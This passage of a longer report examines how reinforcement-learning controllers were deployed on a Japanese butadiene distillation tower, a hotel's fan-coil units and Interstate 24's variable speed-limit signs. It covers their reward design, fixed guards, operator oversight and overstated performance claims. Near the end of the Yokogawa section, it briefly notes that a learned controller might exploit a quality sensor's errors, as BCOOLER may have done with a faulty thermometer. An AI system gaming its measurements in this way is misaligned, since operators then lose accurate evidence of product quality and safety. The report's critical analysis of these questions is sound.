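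Fixed safeguards constrain the learned policy, including one that stops a valve from moving more than ten percentage points per five-minute cycle. Units can return to service more easily than at the Trane sites. A unit can move from shadow to active control after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator promotes it, and it returns to shadow automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. These thresholds are lenient for a hotel, but the system can send commands only to units that also have "live" status in a separate register.

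Running in shadow has already exposed problems without affecting the guests. The policy had never trained on some of the fan-coil units, and for these it recommended swinging the valves between fully open and fully closed. Their fans were off in 23% of cycles, whereas fans in the training data were always on. Shadow running can't show whether the policy saves energy, because its recommendations aren't applied to the valves. Ali and colleagues plan to test for savings in a live trial on alternate days, once the hotel's energy meter has been repaired.

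## A distillation tower in Japan: steam use against product quality and stability

A learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation tower in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022, except during maintenance shutdowns. The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. It belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the elastomers business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The controller comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems.

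The tower's owner pays for the steam that heats it and loses money when the product fails its specification, so this trade-off falls mostly within one company. That makes it simpler than dividing costs between a landlord and a clinic. But the operators have to work with the controller, and the plant's neighbours could be harmed by a serious accident because the tower is full of flammable hydrocarbons.

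### Two valves, every fifteen minutes

A distillation tower separates liquids by boiling point. Heat boils the liquid at the bottom, and the rising vapour becomes richer in the substances that boil at the lowest temperatures. Butadiene boils at almost the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the separation is easily disturbed, and a fluctuating liquid level can spoil the product.

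Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the tower gets its heat from a boiler, which burns fuel, and from waste heat elsewhere in the plant, which is cheaper but varies. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature also disturb the tower. Steam is the dependable source, so an operator who wants a shift without disruptions has a reason to use plenty of it.

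According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had already failed to automate the job with two conventional methods. One was the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that runs its valves and alarms. Such systems mostly rely on PID control, which corrects a valve based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The other was advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the targets of PID loops.

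Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at ENEOS Materials, said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the team deliberately left working PID and APC loops alone. It looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action, had useful data and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use. This was a sensible way to limit the risk of a new method, but it also meant that the learned controller would be compared only with human operators.

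### Learning in small steps

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It grew out of a method for training robots with many moving parts, says Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related algorithm built for larger problems.

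Dynamic policy programming is the learning rule. It estimates the future reward of each action, as other methods do, but it also penalises the policy for changing too much at once. In its standard form, each step contributes

reward − (1/η) × log(new probability of the action ÷ old probability)

to the total that training maximises, and the number η sets how fast the policy can change. Suppose the policy opens a valve slightly half the time and leaves it alone half the time, and new data suggest that opening it is worth one point more. A program that always took the best-looking action would now open the valve every time. With η = 1, dynamic policy programming raises the probability from 50% to 73%. If the data were misleading, the next round has a smaller mistake to undo. This caution is what lets the method learn stably from few samples, according to Zhu and colleagues.

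The kernel measures how closely the sensor readings in a new situation resemble those from earlier situations, and the program uses this similarity to evaluate the new situation. This takes a lot of computation in a plant with many sensors, so Zhu and colleagues use a faster approximation.

"Factorial" refers to splitting up the action so that the program scores each valve's moves separately. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost ten million joint moves, but only 50 moves to score separately. For two valves the reduction is from 25 to 10, so this part of the design probably mattered less at Yokkaichi than it would across a whole plant.

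Hasegawa says that FKDPP needed about 30 learning trials to produce a control model. All of them took place in a simulator, whereas the controller in the two commercial buildings had to experiment on the real chillers.

### The goals are public and the weights are not

Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, says in Yokogawa (2023) that reward function design is the key to reinforcement learning and should closely incorporate engineers' knowledge of the process. In the general form Gopalakrishnan describes, the program receives a reward for moving towards the desired outcome and a growing penalty for moving away from it, and it may not cross certain boundaries.

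Yokogawa names the goals for the Yokkaichi tower (a steady level, maximum use of waste heat and a product within specification) but gives no weights for them in its press releases or staff interviews. The most specific figure comes from the plant's staff, who say the model keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%.

Very different rewards would fit that description. One could lead the controller to use extra steam to keep the level close to its target at all times, while another could lead it to let the level drift to 4.9% off target whenever spare waste heat was available. It is also unclear whether the reward includes product quality or the controller protects quality only indirectly, by keeping the level steady. This matters if someone tightens the band to 2%, because the controller might then need more steam to counter every dip in the waste heat. The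 staff hope to improve both stability and energy savings, which may be possible with a better model, but at some point the two goals will conflict.

The division of labour between the two companies is better documented. They say in Yokogawa (2022) that JSR set the problems for the AI to solve and judged its safety and validity, while Yokogawa specified and built the system. Hasegawa adds that the plant's owner defined success as a stable process that ran without intervention, stayed within specification and drew its heat mainly from recovered waste energy. Yokogawa's engineers presumably turned these goals into numbers.

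Veteran operators also had some influence, because the companies checked whether they were satisfied with the controller's instructions before letting the controller carry them out. *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) proposes a more formal version, in which a program derives the reward from experts' preferences. It addresses the same problem the Trane engineers faced, that a suitable objective for a complex process is hard to write down.

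### Six months of advice before control

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from METI, Japan's economy ministry. Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi proposed it to Masataka Masutani, who ran production engineering at the JSR unit. They had served together on the committee that wrote METI's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, which may help explain why the handover was gradual.

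Engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data and trained FKDPP in it. They then tested the resulting model on past records to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they fed it live data without letting it control the plant. Sakura says that the team went back to training whenever the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

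For the next six months, the model recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed each one and typed it into the DCS if they accepted it. Google's operators had found this kind of work too time-consuming, but the operators at Yokkaichi were already adjusting the valves by hand. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,000 chances to compare the model's recommendations with their own judgment.

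The advisory stage tests only the settings that operators accept, and the ones they reject are likely to be the most unusual. Neither company has said in its accounts of the trial how many recommendations the operators rejected. That number would be useful, because the AI evidently still surprised operators after it took direct control. During the first weeks, several phoned a member of staff to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

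### The 35 days and the four years since

The controller ran the two valves for 840 hours, from 17 January 2022 until the plant closed for annual maintenance on 21 February. Sakura reports that no operator took over and that all the product met its specification. The plant then used the controller for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and the feedstock changed daily, before formally adopting it in March 2023. Yokogawa reports 40% lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. In 2026 Sakura said that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without any problem related to the model.

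The four years of use are the most convincing part of this record, because a company has little reason to leave a controller on a production tower that long if it spoils the product. The other results are less convincing, including the absence of substandard product in the 35-day trial. Hasegawa writes that the tower had already produced good butadiene most of the time, with occasional brief upsets, and that quality during the trial equalled that of average periods of normal operation. If upsets had come at random about once every two months, more than half of all 35-day periods would have passed without one.

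The 40% figure is also relative only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 release. If the tower used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the tower's steam. Some later accounts leave out this qualification. *Smart control, real impact* (2025), by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues at Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, reports that steam consumption "for the controlled column" fell by approximately 40%.

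Any working automatic controller might have achieved some of the saving. It could act more often than once every 15 minutes and, as the plant's staff point out, move both valves at once, which a person can't. The staff say that APC had failed on this tower, so manual control was the real alternative at the time. But they give no details of those attempts, and nobody has reported testing a newly tuned conventional controller against FKDPP, though that would be worth doing. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, explains that model predictive control and similar methods are popular because they already meet many of the industry's requirements. The simulator used to train FKDPP could have helped engineers design such a controller, and the plant could have alternated between it and FKDPP, as the Trane sites did with their controllers.

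The closest thing to such a comparison is a study by Zhu and colleagues of a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, a different chemical. Their algorithm learned a stable policy without being given a model of the process, increased production, and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. That is a good result for an algorithm that learned from scratch, but it gives no reason to expect a saving of 40% over a well-designed conventional controller.

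The companies' accounts conflict on how well the model coped with change. In a 2023 release, Yokogawa lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model" stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the 2022 shutdown, and Donepudi and colleagues add that it needed no retraining. But in its interviews with plant staff, Yokogawa reports that a new version with higher stability began operation in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both could be true if the old model ran briefly before the new one replaced it. Otherwise, the year of stable operation was achieved with a model that engineers had revised after seeing how the first one behaved, which would be normal engineering but weaker evidence of robustness.

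Almost all of this information comes from the companies themselves. Hasegawa wrote the 2023 trade article, a Yokogawa consultant gave the 2025 interview, and Gopalakrishnan says the customer calculated the 40% figure. Even the casebook METI published on the trials it subsidised draws on interviews with the participants. But ENEOS Materials pays the steam bill, so it has a reason to get the calculation right.

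### Safety systems outside the controller

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura says. Fixed rules limited what the controller could do to the valves. These rules are guards in the sense used for the lifts and chillers. The DCS kept its existing alarms and its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. It also works alongside the plant's emergency shutdown and fire protection systems, and the companies planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

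The alarms, interlocks and emergency systems predate the learned controller, and none of them depends on its reward. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. The engineers at Yokkaichi didn't need to build hard constraints into the policy, because other equipment enforced the most important limits.

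Process plants usually give their emergency systems separate sensors and shut-off valves, so that one fault can't disable both control and protection. The chiller plant's automatic removal rule probably lacked this independence. Yokogawa does not say which sensors at the butadiene tower are separate.

Interlocks and shutdown systems respond to dangerous conditions. They would not respond to a controller that wasted steam or kept the product barely within specification, so the plant still needs product tests and energy records to catch those faults.

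The operators could also switch the AI off at any time, but their phone calls suggest that this was hard to do in practice. The trial would count as a success only if it ran for at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control. An operator who stopped it on day 20 might have ruined a government-subsidised project, so several understandably asked first. The 35 days without a takeover therefore reflect the operators' restraint as well as the controller's reliability. Allowing a few precautionary stops without counting them as failures would have put less pressure on the operators.

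The chillers had a conventional controller to fall back on, but if the AI at this tower is stopped, a person has to adjust two valves every 15 minutes, because nothing else had worked. Masutani has said that experienced staff are retiring across the industry, and in 2022 described a shortage of replacements. After four years of automatic operation, some of the people on shift may never have run the tower by hand for long. Regular shifts under manual control would keep operators in practice but would use some extra steam.

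### From one tower to a standard feature

Yokogawa has since used the algorithm at larger plants. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated FKDPP agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out so the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, as at Yokkaichi, and introduced them in three phases.

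Initial results show 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa announced these results while the evaluation was still under way. Using less amine and steam saves money but could leave more acid gas in the product, which is a risk for whoever receives it, because hydrogen sulphide is poisonous and corrosive. Yokogawa reports better process stability but gives no figures for the purity of the treated gas.

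Gopalakrishnan also describes a trial at a Japanese craft brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240, without mentioning how the beer tasted.

None of these accounts reports a failure, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a company that tried the algorithm and gave up would have little reason to announce it.

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of Yokogawa's main control system. Version R7.02 of CENTUM, on sale since 19 November 2026, has built-in AI functions, according to Yokogawa (2026). Donepudi and colleagues described an earlier setup, in which a separate computer ran the learned policy and exchanged data with the DCS. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, the policy in the new version runs inside the field controller, the device that executes the plant's ordinary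 control loops, and operators monitor it like a PID loop.

R7.02 also includes a software sensor that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. A plant could use it to give a learned controller quality estimates sooner than laboratory tests could. But the controller might learn to exploit the sensor's errors, as BCOOLER may have done with a faulty thermometer, so the plant would still need laboratory tests as an independent check.

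Gopalakrishnan expects a deployment to take one to two years, mostly for testing and validation. At Yokkaichi, the plant and its supplier chose to have the controller's advice entered by hand for six months. Customers who receive the function in a routine upgrade may feel less need to do the same.

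## Variable speed limits on a Tennessee motorway: safety against travel time and drivers' trust

About 160,000 vehicles a day use Interstate 24 south-east of Nashville, Tennessee. On most mornings traffic repeatedly slows to a crawl and speeds up again, and drivers who reach the back of a queue too fast run into the cars ahead. To warn drivers, the Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) installed 67 electronic speed-limit signs along 17 miles (27 km) of the road, about half a mile apart. Since 8 March 2024 a learned controller has chosen a new limit for every sign every 30 seconds.

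Lower limits may prevent crashes but can also make journeys longer, and drivers face both the danger and the delay. They had no part in writing the controller's objective and, unlike the operators at Yokkaichi, can't switch it off. But they can ignore the posted limits, so the effect of those limits depends on whether drivers trust the signs.

The signs first went live on 20 June 2023 with a rule-based algorithm that posted roughly the slowest speed measured nearby. Researchers at Vanderbilt University built its replacement. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement as the first of its kind on a real road.

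### One policy for 67 signs

Each sign has its own controller, but all use the same policy. A controller receives the average speed and occupancy near its sign, the same two readings from the next sensor upstream (towards the approaching drivers), and the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream. Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor's detection zone, so it rises as traffic gets denser. The controller then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

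The signs set their speed limits in order, starting with the one furthest downstream. If that sign shows 30 because of a queue, the signs leading up to it can show 60, 50 and 40, so that drivers slow down in steps.

The team trained the policy entirely in a traffic simulator, so its training involved no experiments on the public, unlike BCOOLER's. The simulated road was seven miles long, with eight controlled signs and a busy slip road. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would choose to obey the limits, although those drivers also slow the cars behind them. For about two months before the launch, the policy received live sensor data without controlling the signs. Each new software version goes through about a month of similar testing at Vanderbilt, followed by acceptance tests with the road authority's own software.

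### The smallest weight has the largest effect

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward that each sign receives at each step:

reward = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

The adaptability term is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is zero. It is meant to keep the limits close to what drivers see around them, and is the closest the reward comes to measuring trust.

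The safety term compares the speed limit on a sign with the limit on the next sign downstream. It adds a bonus for a suitable step, such as 50 mph before 40 mph. If a sign's limit exceeds the next one by more than 10 mph, the term becomes −2 × (difference ÷ 10), so 70 mph before 40 mph scores −6.

The mobility term depends on the measured traffic speed v, capped at 70 mph:

mobility = (e^(v/70) − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

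This equals 1 at 70 mph and about 0.38 at 35 mph.

Mobility has the largest weight, and the MARVEL paper attributes the policy's good traffic flow to the importance of that term. But the terms have very different scales. After weighting, raising the traffic speed from 35 to 70 mph adds 0.31 to the reward at each step, whereas showing a 40 mph limit in traffic moving at 35 mph subtracts 2, and showing a 70 mph limit before a 40 mph one subtracts 1.8. The goal with the smallest weight therefore has the largest penalty, so someone reading only the weights would misjudge the policy's priorities.

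The researchers chose the weights by hyperparameter search, training with different settings and keeping those that performed best. They judged finished policies by the length of the queues and by how much speeds varied between neighbouring sensors. They do not say how much extra queueing they would have accepted for a given reduction in speed variation, though that choice determined the trade-off between safety and delay. The reward does not directly include crashes or minutes of delay.

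### Longer queues in simulation

In the simulator, both the old rules and the learned policy cut the variation in speed by about 60% compared with having no variable limits, but both also lengthened the queues. When 5% of drivers obeyed the limits, the longest queue was 1.5 times as long as without them under the old rules, and 1.3 times as long under the learned policy. When everyone obeyed, it was 7.4 times as long under the old rules and 4.1 times as long under the learned policy.

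The learned policy was therefore better than the old rules on queues and about equal on speed variation. The paper's abstract reports a 58.6% improvement in mobility, which matches the test in which 50% of drivers obeyed the limits. If 5% obeyed, as the team expected on this road, the longest queue was only 14% shorter than under the old rules.

The controller could add less travel time on the real road than it did in the simulations. The simulations left out the capacity drop, in which a road carries fewer vehicles once a queue has formed, so preventing a queue could not speed anyone up. The queue figures also don't count the delay saved by avoiding crashes that block lanes. Still, an earlier version of the controller showed the same conflict between safety and travel time. U.S. DOT's *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (2024) reports that it reduced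 speed variation by 32.7% in simulation and increased delay by 5%.

### Limits that drivers can understand

A mask and three guards restrict what the policy can post on the signs. The mask enforces a federal rule that, as drivers approach a slowdown, the limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The safety term encourages the policy to follow this rule, but trained policies still broke it occasionally in simulation. The mask prevents this by removing forbidden limits before the policy picks one. If the next sign shows 40, only 30, 40 and 50 remain, so a policy that would have posted 60 will typically post 50. This made the rule a hard constraint, with almost no effect on simulated traffic.

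The first guard, speed matching, keeps limits close to the actual traffic speed, which the road authority requires so that it can explain them to motorists. If the policy chooses 70 mph in dense traffic moving at 43 mph, the guard rounds the traffic speed up to the next ten and posts 50. It also raises a limit that is too low, such as 30. If traffic is moving at 52 mph and the next sign shows 40, the guard posts 50, because 60 would break the federal rule.

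The published formulas for the reward and this guard conflict. When traffic moves at 33 mph, training penalises the policy for showing anything but 30, but the guard rounds 33 up and posts 40. The guard would therefore override the limit the policy was trained to show whenever traffic moves at between 30 and 35 mph. Lowering the reward's threshold from 35 to 30 mph and retraining should remove most of the conflict.

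Speed matching also prevents the signs from being used to dissolve waves of braking. A controller can sometimes do this by slowing drivers well before they reach a wave, so that fewer cars join the jam while it clears. Those drivers see an open road, so the low limit seems pointless to them. Zhang and colleagues note that a Dutch system based on this idea resolved nearly 80% of such waves when active. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that optimal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on a 5.6 km stretch of I-24 on the days it modelled. That figure is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, but it suggests that keeping limits believable may make drivers' journeys longer than necessary. A separate experiment on the same road tried to smooth the waves with cruise control instead.

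The second guard caps the policy's chosen speed limit at the legal maximum. The maximum is 70 mph on most of the road and 65 or 55 on some segments, but operators in the traffic management centre can set another one during roadworks or special events. They can therefore lower the posted limits without retraining the policy. The centre's software also checks the limits before posting them.

The third guard prevents a sign from showing a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. Drivers who met limits of 30, 60 and then 50 mph would speed up for half a mile and brake again. The guard gives the middle sign the higher of its neighbours' limits, which makes the sequence 30, 50, 50. An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives the formula with the lower neighbour's limit instead,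 which makes the sequence 30, 30, 50. Both sequences obey the federal rule, but the second would keep drivers at 30 mph for an extra half mile. Vanderbilt has released the controller's code, so outsiders should be able to check which version it uses.

### How often the guards intervene

The team reports that the learned policy makes up to 98% of decisions without a guard intervening. Over the first six months, that share varied a lot depending on which signs and hours were included.

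| Decisions no guard changed | All signs | Only signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Nashville, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Towards Nashville, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Away from Nashville, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Away from Nashville, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving out the signs with lower maxima is defensible. The policy had no information about those maxima, so on an empty road it chooses 70 and the guard lowers this to 55 or 65 every 30 seconds. These corrections are a poor measure of how well the policy handles traffic.

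Averaging over the whole day is harder to justify because thousands of easy decisions raise the average. At 3 a.m., for example, the right limit on most of the road is nearly always 70 mph. In the afternoon peak away from Nashville, guards changed more than one in eight decisions even on the 70 mph signs, mostly through speed matching. The conflict between 30 and 35 mph may explain some of those changes.

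The 98% of decisions attributed to the policy also includes those that the mask influenced. A fuller record would show how often the mask removed the policy's preferred limit. A low rate of intervention does not prove that a policy is safe, because a guard can only correct the faults its designers anticipated.

CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* gives the figure as "98% effectiveness" and does not mention excluded signs. The post also highlights 70 million decisions, which is just 67 signs multiplied by the number of half-minutes in a year.

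### Checking the warnings with cameras

The team tested whether drivers were warned before they reached slow traffic. If a vehicle slowed to below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 when the vehicle passed it. A warning was false if a sign showed 30 but the vehicle stayed more than 10 mph above that limit until the next sign.

The controller uses average speeds reported by roadside radar, which it averages again over 90 seconds and across all lanes. A separate network of 276 cameras on tall poles tracks individual vehicles along about four miles of the road. The researchers used the camera data to build a detailed map of speeds for 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and calculate what virtual vehicles would have encountered at seven signs.

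| Controller | Data given to the controller | Data used to check it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Old rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

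The system missed 2% of the slowdowns that called for a warning when judged by its own sensors, but 11.4% when judged by the cameras. Averaging the sensor data hides short, sharp slowdowns from the controller, and evaluating the controller on the same averages hides the resulting mistakes. The cameras also showed that most of the warnings that looked false on radar were right. The chiller plant had a similar weakness, because the sensor that set the limit also determined whether the plant had respected it.

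The comparison with the old rules is the best evidence for the learned policy. The learned policy missed 11.4% of warnings, compared with 25.6% for the old rules, and gave no more false warnings. The test somewhat favours the learned policy, because its training reward heavily penalised failing to show 30 in slow traffic. The old rules also only calculated limits in the background while the learned policy ran the signs, so nobody saw how traffic would have responded to the old rules' limits. This gap matters little if few drivers react to the signs.

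The learned policy also responded to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old rules. The researchers identified the start of each event by hand from radar data, so this result is less independent than the camera test. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff now point their cameras at places where the speed limits on the signs drop unexpectedly.

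### One limit for every lane

TDOT requires the same limit across all lanes, although the equipment could show different ones. Separate limits would have reduced missed warnings from 6.0% to 3.9% but raised false warnings from 0.8% to 1.6%, according to the estimates in the last two rows of the table.

These results come from replaying recorded traffic, so they leave out how drivers would react to four different speed limits posted above the road. Some might change lanes to get a higher limit, which would create a new danger. The single limit seems reasonable, especially since better sensor data would help more than separate limits. Replacing the radar averages with camera averages raised correct warnings by 5.4 percentage points, while separating the lanes added only 2.1.

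### Where the 26% comes from

Zhang and colleagues state that the signs reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and grouped crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning that it showed a speed limit below its maximum.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
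| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

They don't show how they got 26%, but it seems to be the sum of the 14% fall in crashes near active signs and the 12% rise near inactive ones. The assumption is presumably that, without the system, crashes near active signs would also have risen by 12%. But the two percentages can't be added. A 12% rise would have meant 20.7 crashes a month near active signs, and the actual 15.8 is 24% below that.

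A more serious problem is how the researchers sorted the crashes. No signs existed in the first year, so they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when signs would have been active. TDOT has since upgraded the radar. If the new sensors meant that fewer crashes were classed as happening while signs were active in the second year, some crashes would move from the first row of the table to the second even if the signs prevented none. The nearly constant total is consistent with this, but also with a real benefit that traffic growth concealed. Traffic rose by 6.6%, so total crashes per vehicle fell by only about 5%.

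U.S. DOT's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) concludes from the project that agencies should check their data before collecting a baseline.

The crash figures also provide very little evidence about reinforcement learning. In the second year, the old rules controlled the signs for more than eight months and the learned policy for less than four, and the researchers combined the data from both to get a larger sample. TDOT (2023) had already reported a 25% fall in crashes, from 272 to 204, in the signs' first two months, long before the learned policy took over. Conventional systems have produced benefits of similar size elsewhere. The 2024 account of the deployment cites a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% after variable limits were introduced.

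### Evaluations since March 2025

*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) provides a better comparison. The University of Tennessee study, funded by TDOT, used three stretches of motorway around Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. Rear-end crashes, the kind that warnings should prevent, were 14.0% below the prediction, and crashes that only damaged property were 3.8% below. Adding up all the study's categories gives a total about 6% lower than predicted.

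They also report an 18.1% fall in suspected serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 of these after the signs went live, against a prediction of 29.3, which would be a 16% increase. An 18.1% fall would require a count of 24, so the 34 may be a misprint. U.S. DOT's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), which summarises their evaluation, gives 18.1% as the fall in all crashes, about three times what the data show.

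Their yearly counts are also relevant to Zhang and colleagues' claim that secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by 50%.

| July to June | Control of the signs | Secondary crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | No signs | 116 | 1,502 |
| 2022–23 | No signs until 20 June | 97 | 1,468 |
| 2023–24 | Old rules, then learned policy from 8 March | 78 | 1,503 |
| 2024–25 | Learned policy | 96 | 1,543 |

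Secondary crashes fell by 18%, from 213 in the two years before the signs appeared to 174 in the two years after. But the count was already falling before then, and in the first full year of the learned policy it was only one lower than in the last year without signs. Counts this small can easily vary by ten or more through chance, and traffic was growing, so this doesn't show that the learned policy did worse than the old rules, though it does make a lasting 50% reduction unlikely.

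Gu and Han did not try to separate the two algorithms. They also write that TDOT deployed its AI decision-support system, the software that runs the learned policy, only in late summer 2025. This contradicts the Vanderbilt team's date of March 2024 and the federal record of the project. Gu and Han may have meant other functions of the same software.

U.S. DOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises TDOT's published final report under a headline crediting the system with a 14% reduction in crashes. This is the figure given earlier, which applies only to active signs, but the headline omits that condition. The summary also reports a broader measure, a 7% fall in primary crashes compared with earlier years, which is close to the total implied by Gu and Han's data. Nobody has yet published a crash comparison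 between the learned policy and the old rules. TDOT could produce one by alternating the two week by week, though it might need several years of data to detect a modest difference.

### The price in minutes

Peak-hour journeys towards Nashville averaged 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs, 32.5 in the first year after and 31.4 in the second. In the other direction they rose from 24.7 minutes to 25.3 and stayed there. Gu and Han also found that congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they think is probably due to the system's cautious settings.

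The signs may not have caused most of this delay. Journeys towards Nashville had already lengthened by more than three minutes in the year before the signs went live, and traffic kept growing afterwards. Gu and Han used comparison roads for crashes but not for travel times, so their data can't show how much delay the signs caused.

Whether the project was worth its cost depends largely on how it affected delay, which is uncertain. TDOT's final report counts lower delay as a benefit and finds a return of $4.98 for every dollar spent. Gu and Han found that delay had increased, left it out of the calculation and estimated a return of $1.13. They also assumed a shorter life for the equipment and discounted future benefits more heavily.

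Their estimate has little room for error. They value the avoided crashes at $10.7 million a year and put the annual cost at $9.5 million, leaving a surplus of $1.2 million. By one of their measures, the cost of delay rose by about $5.3 million between the last year without signs and the first year with them. If the signs caused a quarter of that increase, the surplus would disappear. It would also disappear if their table's count of 34 serious-injury crashes is correct, because the return would fall to about $0.75 per dollar.

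### Whether drivers obey

Gu and Han measured how closely traffic in each lane followed the posted limits between September 2023 and April 2024, mostly under the old rules. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane. It was also lower in the morning traffic towards Nashville than in the afternoon traffic going home. They attribute this difference to commuters hurrying to work.

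The single limit for all lanes may be part of the reason. The controller works from an average across the lanes, so its limit will often be too low for the fastest one. Compliance is also an unreliable measure of trust on this road, because in a jam moving at 20 mph everyone obeys a limit of 30. A better test, which the cameras on I-24 could measure, would be how drivers behave a mile before the queue, where the road is still clear and the sign shows 50.

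Gu and Han warn that drivers may get used to ignoring the signs, and recommend police or automatic enforcement during congestion. Enforcement would make the limits more effective, but the MARVEL simulations suggest it could lengthen the queues. Before adopting enforcement, TDOT should decide how much extra travel time it is willing to impose for fewer crashes, and tell drivers what it decided.

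## Cruise control that smooths traffic: fuel savings for all, gaps for the driver who makes them

In November 2022, seven months before Interstate 24's speed-limit signs went live, researchers tried to smooth the road's rush-hour traffic by driving 100 cars with modified cruise control among the commuters for five days. The partners were four American universities, Nissan and TDOT, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. Their project, CIRCLES, aims to reduce fuel use for all traffic by controlling a few cars, according to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) puts the target at a reduction of at least 10%.

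The controlled cars smooth traffic by leaving larger gaps. Other drivers may cut into those gaps, while much of the fuel saving goes to people further back, who may not know about the experiment. Unlike motorists subject to the speed-limit signs, drivers of the controlled cars can switch the system off, so the scheme depends on their consent to being cut in on.

### How one steady car damps a wave

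Stop-and-go waves form in dense traffic even without a crash or a lane closure. One driver brakes, the next reacts slightly late and brakes slightly harder, and so on until cars farther back stop. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the wave travels backwards along the road. Everyone who passes through it burns extra fuel speeding up again.

In an earlier experiment, about 20 people drove round a circular track with one car that could control its own speed. While a person controlled that car, a wave appeared and became stable after around 90 seconds, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The wave vanished soon after the automatic control was switched on and came back when it was switched off. The technique doesn't require machine learning. In one experiment in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), a human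 driver carried out the strategy.

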